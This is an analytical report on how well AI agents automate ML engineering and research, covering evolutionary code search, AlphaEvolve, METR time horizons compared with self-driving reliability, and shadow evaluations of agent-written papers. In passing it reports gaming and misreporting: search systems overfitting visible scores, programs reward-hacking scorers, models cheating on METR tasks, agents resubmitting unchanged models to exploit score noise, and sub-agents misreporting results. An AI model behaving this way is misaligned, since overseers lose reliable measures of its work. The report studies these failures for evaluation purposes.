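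Fresh test data can reveal less obvious failures. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied four search systems, partly on programming-contest problems where contestants see one score but the organisers use a hidden one for the final ranking. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, raising the visible score without improving the hidden one. On one problem, a system improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden test, while another system gained 1,606.

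### Loops that tune the training itself

Improvements to the training recipe, meaning the network's design and training settings, are harder to score than faster kernels, which leave the trained model unchanged. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent searches for better recipes by repeatedly changing a training script, training a small model for a short time and keeping the change if the model's prediction error falls.

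Karpathy ran it on nanochat for about two days. In roughly 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 changes that helped, and together they made a larger model train 11% faster. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each sped up training by about half a per cent. An agent can search all night for gains that an engineer might consider too small to look for one at a time.

The count of 20 is weak evidence by itself. If none of the 700 changes did anything, but random variation made 5% of them look useful, the agent would still have found 35 apparent improvements. The test on a larger model is much more convincing, because changes that only looked useful by chance on the small model would not have made the larger one train faster. Nanochat's larger models are still tiny compared with those of the leading companies, so we don't know whether the gains would hold at that scale.

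Some critics objected that autoresearch was just AutoML (automated machine learning). Researchers have used AutoML software for years to search for good training settings and network designs without a language model, usually among options that a person has listed in advance. Karpathy replied that these older methods were far weaker, since a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

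A study by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that both sides are partly right. They examined 121 runs of evolutionary coding systems on mathematics and programming contests, not on training, and used a language model to classify every change by type. The most common type was adjusting a number, which is what AutoML software does. But changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score, and AutoML software can make those only if someone has thought of them beforehand.

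The searches were also wasteful. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Each run had 100 rounds, yet the best program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one, so most of the effort went into versions that did not lead to it. A person would soon get bored working this way, but for a machine the only drawback is the cost, which is often low. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, beat the best published result on one fairly easy problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model.

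More elaborate search strategies don't necessarily help. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched complicated evolutionary ones. Qu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which kernel to work on next: a language model that read the archive, and a fixed formula. Given the same amount of time, the language model won on 35 of 38 problems because it got through 2.4 times as many correct attempts, not because it chose noticeably better.

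Amazon's system could also improve parts of itself. A separate group of agents watched the search and repaired faults in the tools that the other agents were using. One repair made the system evaluate 3.6 times as many kernels an hour. People had to approve these repairs, which made the search faster but left the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, no better at writing kernels. For the system to improve its own model, the faster kernels would have to help Anthropic train a stronger Claude, and the arithmetic of Gemini's 1% applies to that step too.

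### The work that people still do

A search system, much like a game-playing program when it practises, makes many attempts and gets an exact score for each. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo a perfect scorer that never needed changing, but someone has to build a new scorer for every engineering problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a project to speed up encrypted computing on Google's chips, in which a programmer wrote the instructions, the first version of the code and the scorer before the search began.

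How much work this takes depends on who does it. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao and one of AlphaEvolve's developers, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each one. They found that the choice of scorer strongly affected the results. AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements to a program produced small improvements in its score, and sometimes did poorly when they didn't.

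Other users found it harder. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians from outside Google who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. They ran so many partly out of enthusiasm, and several published papers on what they found. But much of the work was working out what to ask for. A mathematician would start with a clear goal, see the system's results, and realise that their description of the goal had left something out.

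A question that makes sense to a mathematician can also work poorly for AlphaEvolve. One old problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did better when people asked it for a program that would spend a fixed time improving the best arrangement so far than when they asked it for an arrangement directly. Experts at Google had spent many months learning tricks like this. Reward hacking added to the work, because some programs got high scores by returning a type of value that the scorer's author had not expected.

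On the clock this report uses for games and driving, the tile-size rule removes one of the four restrictions, the time limit. Google's engineers had been free to spend months on their own rule, and AlphaEvolve's was still faster, so as far as anyone has shown, people no longer beat the machine on that problem, however long they have. The other three restrictions remain, because people chose the problem, wrote the scorer (in Go, the rules already define winning) and stepped in when the search went wrong.

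Agents have also begun to do some of this work. In the version of AlphaEvolve that the mathematicians used, one language model turns a plain description into a draft of the problem statement, the starting program and the scorer, and another checks for known ways of cheating. In Google's internal tests, the descriptions and drafts were not always right the first time, so the mathematicians ran a short trial and checked the results themselves before starting a search that could last for days.

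## How fast the achievable task length grows, compared with driving

We can't directly compare a faster kernel with a safer car because they are measured in different units. METR's time horizon comes closest to a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length it completes 80% of the time. Both measure how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

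### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper by METR, begins by timing people on the tasks. It draws on more than 800 attempts by professionals in software, ML and cybersecurity, totaling 2,529 hours. The easiest tasks, such as picking out a certain kind of file from a list of four, take seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. It takes 8 hours to write kernels that make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

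A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). One very slow time raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. Failed attempts don't count, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks that take a minute or more.

Agents then try every task several times, eight in the original study and six now, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

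*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(*h*/*t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%. Halving the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^β. METR's average value for β is about 0.6, which makes that factor 1.82. At this slope, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 65% of one-hour tasks, 77% of half-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

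### From one hour to at least 16

In January 2026 METR re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table combines those estimates with later ones for two newer models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
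| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the achievable task length doubled about every 3.7 months. METR's trend lines give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so starting the line later gives a faster forecast. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time in recent years.

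On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The estimates in the first four rows of the table predate the correction, so they may be somewhat too high.

The pace has surprised even people close to the measurements. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had already made her forecast look much too cautious, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she thought the general conclusion held.

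In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and tasks with less clear goals. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

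### How solid is the doubling time?

The speed of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

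An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

A doubling also represents more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold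 increases.

This finding may explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024, because leading models crossed the easy stretch around then. But it can't explain the fast growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, which took place entirely at task lengths above 30 minutes.

### The same measure applied to driving

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR examined whether other kinds of work showed similar trends, including science questions, mathematics contests, programming, operating a computer through its screen, and driving. Horizons for software and reasoning doubled every 2 to 6 months, while the horizon of Tesla's driving system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no field in which exponential growth was clearly slowing.

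Horizons varied even more in length than in growth rate. For tasks that required operating a computer by looking at its screen and clicking, agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but they grew at a similar rate and were about two years behind. So a short horizon doesn't by itself mean that a field will develop as slowly as driving.

Many of these estimates are rough because, for most of the tests, METR had only public scores and approximate human times. Some of the times came from METR researcher Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on mathematics problems and remembered how long programming puzzles had taken him when preparing for job interviews. METR treats each field's result as noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

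METR used a different method for driving because a drive has no fixed beginning, end or difficulty to use for scoring. It started from the average distance Teslas cover between disengagements, the moments when the human driver takes over. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two apps. METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

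The last step is to convert the average time between failures into a 50% horizon. If a car fails at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, its chance of driving *t* minutes without a failure is e^(−*t*/*k*). This chance is 50% when *t* = *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. A car that needs its driver once an hour on average therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

The 20-month figure has two problems. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, which would make the horizon look longer. And Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the data METR would need. Hubbard's count of 4.9 stops for remote help per thousand miles is a rough substitute for that data, and at 30 miles an hour it implies a 50% horizon of about 4.7 hours. However, a stop for remote help isn't equivalent to a driver taking the wheel, and the two quarters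 Hubbard compared are too short a period to estimate a doubling time.

If the estimates are right, the growth rates differ greatly. Over three years, a four-month doubling time multiplies the achievable task length by 512, and a 20-month doubling time multiplies it by about 3.5.

Longer horizons also have more uses in ML engineering than in driving. Most people want a car for the same short trips every year, so nearly all of the growth in a self-driving car's horizon just makes those trips more reliable. An ML engineer can use a better agent on longer tasks, or on the same tasks with fewer failures.

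### What each further nine costs

We can use METR's curve to estimate how much growth a given level of reliability requires. The calculation below is not METR's, and it assumes that the slope of 0.6 holds at every level of success, including those METR has never measured.

To find the length at which success reaches *p*, we solve the logistic formula for *t*. The answer is that *t* is shorter than the 50% horizon by

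log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / β

halvings. For 80%, this is ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings, which makes the 80% horizon about 5 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For 99% it is 7.7 halvings, or about 200 times shorter. The last column of the table applies the results to a model with a 12-hour horizon, the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Halvings below the 50% horizon | Times shorter | Horizon of a 12-hour model |
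|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 3.7 | 13 | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 7.7 | 200 | 3.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 2,900 | 15 seconds |

By this estimate, an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 3.6 minutes or less. The last two rows are especially uncertain. The 99% horizon falls in the range where Fithian found that human time hardly affects difficulty, so the true figure could be far from 3.6 minutes.

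By the same formula, the horizon must double about 3.8 times (ln 10 / 0.6) to add a nine, which is a tenfold reduction in failures on tasks of a fixed length. Strictly, the odds of failure fall tenfold, but for a reliable system this is nearly the same thing. Adding a nine takes about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than 6 years if it doubles every 20 months.

The driving figure needs an adjustment because METR assumed a constant failure rate for cars, not a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. With a constant rate, doubling the horizon halves the failures on short trips. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, so it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about five and a half years. Both the adjusted and unadjusted figures are much longer than the roughly two years per nine that Karpathy estimates from his time at Tesla. His estimate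 comes from experience with an earlier version of the system, and METR's comes from owners' records, so neither is enough to establish how fast Tesla's reliability has improved.

Karpathy's claim that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work fits both fields. If a horizon doubles at regular intervals and the curve keeps its shape, each nine takes as long as the one before. We can therefore tell which history ML engineering is following only from the length of the intervals.

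Chess seems to have been slower still. AI Impacts estimates that programs rose from about 800 Elo points in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. Because 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, a tenfold improvement in the odds against a fixed opponent took more than nine years on average. But a program only has to win more than half its games against the best player to surpass them, so nobody needed one that won 99.999% of the time.

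In ML engineering, a kernel search can also tolerate frequent failures, but code that controls a company's largest training run needs several nines.

Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. If its horizon doubles 3.8 times, it can complete half of the tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) and about 91% of the 12-hour tasks. Reaching 99% reliability on the month-long tasks would take another 7.7 doublings.

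If the achievable task length doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, models would complete month-long tasks half the time by about May 2027, 80% of the time by early 2028, and 99% of the time around the end of 2029. If it doubled every 20 months, they would not reach the 50% level until mid-2032. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a central estimate of mid-2029 for the 50% level, or as early as 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues.

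A tenfold fall in failures every 15 months is slower than the pace that would match games, where it would take only months, and faster than the pace that would match driving, where it would take about two years. On METR's fastest trend, with achievable task length doubling every 89 days, a tenfold fall would take about 11 months.

### Why reliability drops faster than a constant failure rate predicts

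The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model, which METR's comparison of domains mentions. A long task has many steps, and an agent must get through all of them. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal error, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the agent's horizon. The agent then has a one-half chance of completing a task as long as its horizon and a one-quarter chance of completing one twice as long.

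METR made the same assumption about Tesla, that the chance of failure per hour stays constant. This is natural for driving on similar roads, where the second hour resembles the first. It predicts an 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The measured gaps between 50% and 80% horizons are wider. In METR's original study, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimates on the older set of tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, almost 11 times shorter. The first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 14. METR made all these estimates before it corrected a regularization mistake in March. Regularization tends to flatten a fitted curve, so the mistake may have exaggerated the gaps.

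A likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how well they suit an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An invented example shows how such variation flattens the curve. Suppose an agent makes a fatal error on average once every 10 hours on half of all tasks, and once every 30 minutes on the other half. Each half follows Ord's model exactly, but together they give a 50% horizon of 67 minutes and an 80% horizon of 14 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 4.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, rather than 3.1 times shorter as in Ord's model, because the harder half lowers the success rate even on short tasks.

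Variation of this kind makes repeated attempts less useful. If an agent failed at random half the time, at least one of five attempts would succeed in 97% of cases. But if it always fails on certain tasks, even a hundred attempts won't help with those. Waymo's repeated trouble with freeway construction zones was of this second kind.

The wider gap also means that each nine takes longer. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.4 instead of 0.6. At that slope, a nine takes 5.7 doublings, or about 23 months at the four-month rate, which is close to Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. One model's figures aren't enough to show that slopes are getting flatter, and in the original study the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon (every 204 days, compared with 207). But the result for ML engineering depends on a slope that METR has measured only roughly.

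### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's achievable task length accurately only if its tests include some tasks the model usually completes and others it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. The confidence interval therefore runs from 5 hours to 66. Lee concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical accident. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

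Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. We therefore can't calculate a growth rate from a lower bound like "at least 16 hours."

Cheating can affect the estimated horizon even more than the shortage of tasks does. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

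Going from 11 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. The estimates vary so much partly because few of the test tasks are too hard for the model, so changing the results of a handful of runs can greatly shift the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

In ML engineering, only the lowest of the three figures would be a safe guide to what an agent can do unsupervised. But counting every run with cheating as a failure may underestimate a model that could have completed the task honestly if the scoring had allowed no shortcut.

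### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes the results nearly useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. They involve no cooperation or competition with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

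The objection about the people mostly concerns the level of the horizon, since ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times hardly affect the doubling time. The objection about the tasks is more serious. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and changing conditions, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took humans equally long. But agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, and METR saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This weakens Witkin's conclusion, although even METR's messier tasks had automatic scorers.

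Real work inside AI companies suggests a much larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching the same success rate on 4-hour tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for faulty tools and unclear requests.

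METR's November update included some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. An agent's 50% horizon on coding tasks, however long, is weak evidence of how it will do on a task like this.

### No measured 99% horizon

The comparison with driving depends most on high reliability, which METR cannot yet measure. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people on them. One broken task in a hundred would hide the difference between a 99% reliable model and a perfect one. Because horizons at 50% and 80% reliability follow similar trends, METR expects those at higher reliability to do the same.

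To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it complete about 300 independent tasks of similar length without failing. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate to be shown requires ten times as many tasks. Waymo can estimate how often its cars have rare types of crash because they have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but METR runs its agents only about a thousand times per model, on tasks that range from seconds to many hours.

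## Attempts at research without an automatic score

A timer can show that one kernel is faster than another, but experts have to read a research paper to decide whether its experiments answer the question and whether the answer is new. Agents that do well when a program scores each attempt may do much worse when they have to judge their own progress.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main question from an unpublished paper, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would any conference submission. They call this method a shadow evaluation. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

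The usual alternative to an automatic score is to send AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. But a developer can easily submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

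### Two questions, six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. For one, the agent had to find out whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could separately control the traits of its persona. These traits are stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, so the agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the changes were harmless.

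Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for AI chips, web access, and several AI tools for reviewing its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues set a five-day limit and later added a sixth day. They also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked both agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

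The engineering went much better. The agents repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and needed help only with the scaffold fault. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The authors were impressed by the agents' reviews of earlier research, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own initial ones. The agents ran into trouble when they had to test those hypotheses and decide what the results meant.

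### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, including poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The persona agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. Its reviewer thought this might be circular.

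The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

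A third failure was that neither agent started over. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing that the alarm was impossible. It could have started a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the failed attempts, to look for another approach. The test may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

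The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and so underestimate what an agent can do, which could include revising a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

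Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Cheating is a frequent problem in scored tests, but Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in either paper. Copies of the model working under the main agent misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

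### What two papers can establish

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Agents that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. With *n* failures and no successes, a tester can rule out a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence only if (1 − *p*)^*n* is below 0.05. Two failed papers therefore rule out only success rates above 78%. Ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 failed papers, and an expert would need days to review each one.

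Neither paper came close to acceptance, and two earlier trial runs had many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold made by the model's developer, OpenAI. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It used data that had changed naturally, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial changes, but it made no new contribution either. The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to a single badly matched scaffold.

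Bias is harder to rule out. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The AI reviewers raised similar objections, which is some reassurance, but they were more lenient and usually gave the drafts a "weak reject".

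The study also had no human comparison. The original researchers worked for months, and nobody knows what a good researcher would have produced in six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that with more time the agents would only have written longer papers with the same faults, because the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. That is a good argument about these agents, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better in the same time.

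### Reproducing a published result

Agents do much better when somebody has already found the answer. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can run the code behind a published paper and recover its results. It describes this as a necessary but easier step towards agents that can do new research.

By 2026 the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, therefore asked how much agents help people with the same kind of work. They chose 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences and picked one result from each to reproduce. Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, attempted ten papers each, with five randomly assigned to be done with GPT-5.4 in Codex and five without any AI. Each session could last up to three hours.

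Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Nadgir and colleagues measured only elapsed time, and in 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person started it, so the saving in human effort may have been larger.

The time limit probably made the AI's advantage look smaller than it was. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit unfinished, while none of the sessions with AI did. If those five had each taken six hours, the geometric mean of the times without AI would rise by a factor of 2^(5/25), or about 1.15, and the ratio would go from 2.11 to roughly 2.4.

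The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only five participants, who had helped to design it. Nadgir and colleagues also did not check every reproduction against a verified answer. But the agents had a clear target, because the published paper gave the number they were trying to recover.

### Reducing known faults in a model

A study from Anthropic comes closer to original research because the agents had to invent their own methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes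 on one chip, and shared the results.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored *b* before training and *s* afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed a fraction (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another has a geometric mean of 8% and an ordinary average of 32.5%. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

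The agents reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed 30 methods covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

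Chen and colleagues nevertheless do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not improve them, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating.

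On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

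### Carrying out research and choosing it

People had chosen the question in all three studies, and the differences between them came from how an agent could tell whether its work was going well. This suggests that the limit of current agents lies within the work of carrying out a project, rather than between choosing a question and carrying out the work.

| Study | What people supplied | How the agent could check its progress | Result |
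|---|---|---|---|
| Nadgir and colleagues | A published result to reproduce | Compare its output with the paper | Work without AI took 2.11 times as long |
| Chen and colleagues | A known fault and several benchmarks | Read a score after each training run | All ten faults reduced |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Its own judgment and AI reviews | Both papers rejected |

In the Anthropic study, agents found out within about an hour if an idea was bad, so they didn't need much judgment. They also didn't vary their approach much. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and the range of ideas narrowed slightly over time while the scores kept rising. Results were no different in the 30 runs that started from a human idea than in the 30 that didn't. Settling early on one approach ruined the two research papers, but it did little harm when a score showed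 that the approach was working.

Research is even harder for agents when they also have to choose the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, which has a lower standard than a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody checked those ratings against human decisions.

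How much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI development can be scored automatically. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, predicts fast progress on efficiency and other measurable goals but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress overall. The shadow evaluation study is more cautious, acknowledging that nobody knows how much leading AI companies depend on open-ended research. A company might make a lot of progress by turning its problems into benchmarks, as Anthropic did. But someone has to notice a new fault in a model before anyone can build a benchmark for it.

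### Rare failures or a missing skill?

The research agents failed in similar ways on both questions they tried. They have not yet reached what Karpathy calls the first nine, which is 90% reliability. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is different because it arises in an unusual situation that engineers can study and fix.

Better scaffolds could fix some of the failures. A simple program can count pages or restart an agent that stops early, and results in reproduction work depend heavily on the scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 51% of their tasks in one scaffold and 95% in another. Much of GPT-5's apparent weakness on the original version of the test also came from the scaffold and the test itself. It scored 26.7%, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), but later scored 84.6% with a different scaffold and corrected tasks.

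Such repairs have not fixed the failures of judgment so far. After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, unless another copy of the model rated the exploration as sufficient. The agents still settled on an approach too early. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, rewrite the scaffold to prevent the failures they had seen. It made sweeping changes based on single runs, much the same mistake the research agents had made, and the changes didn't solve the main problems. In the second-model test, the agent was restarted after it stopped early, but it then ran out of money.

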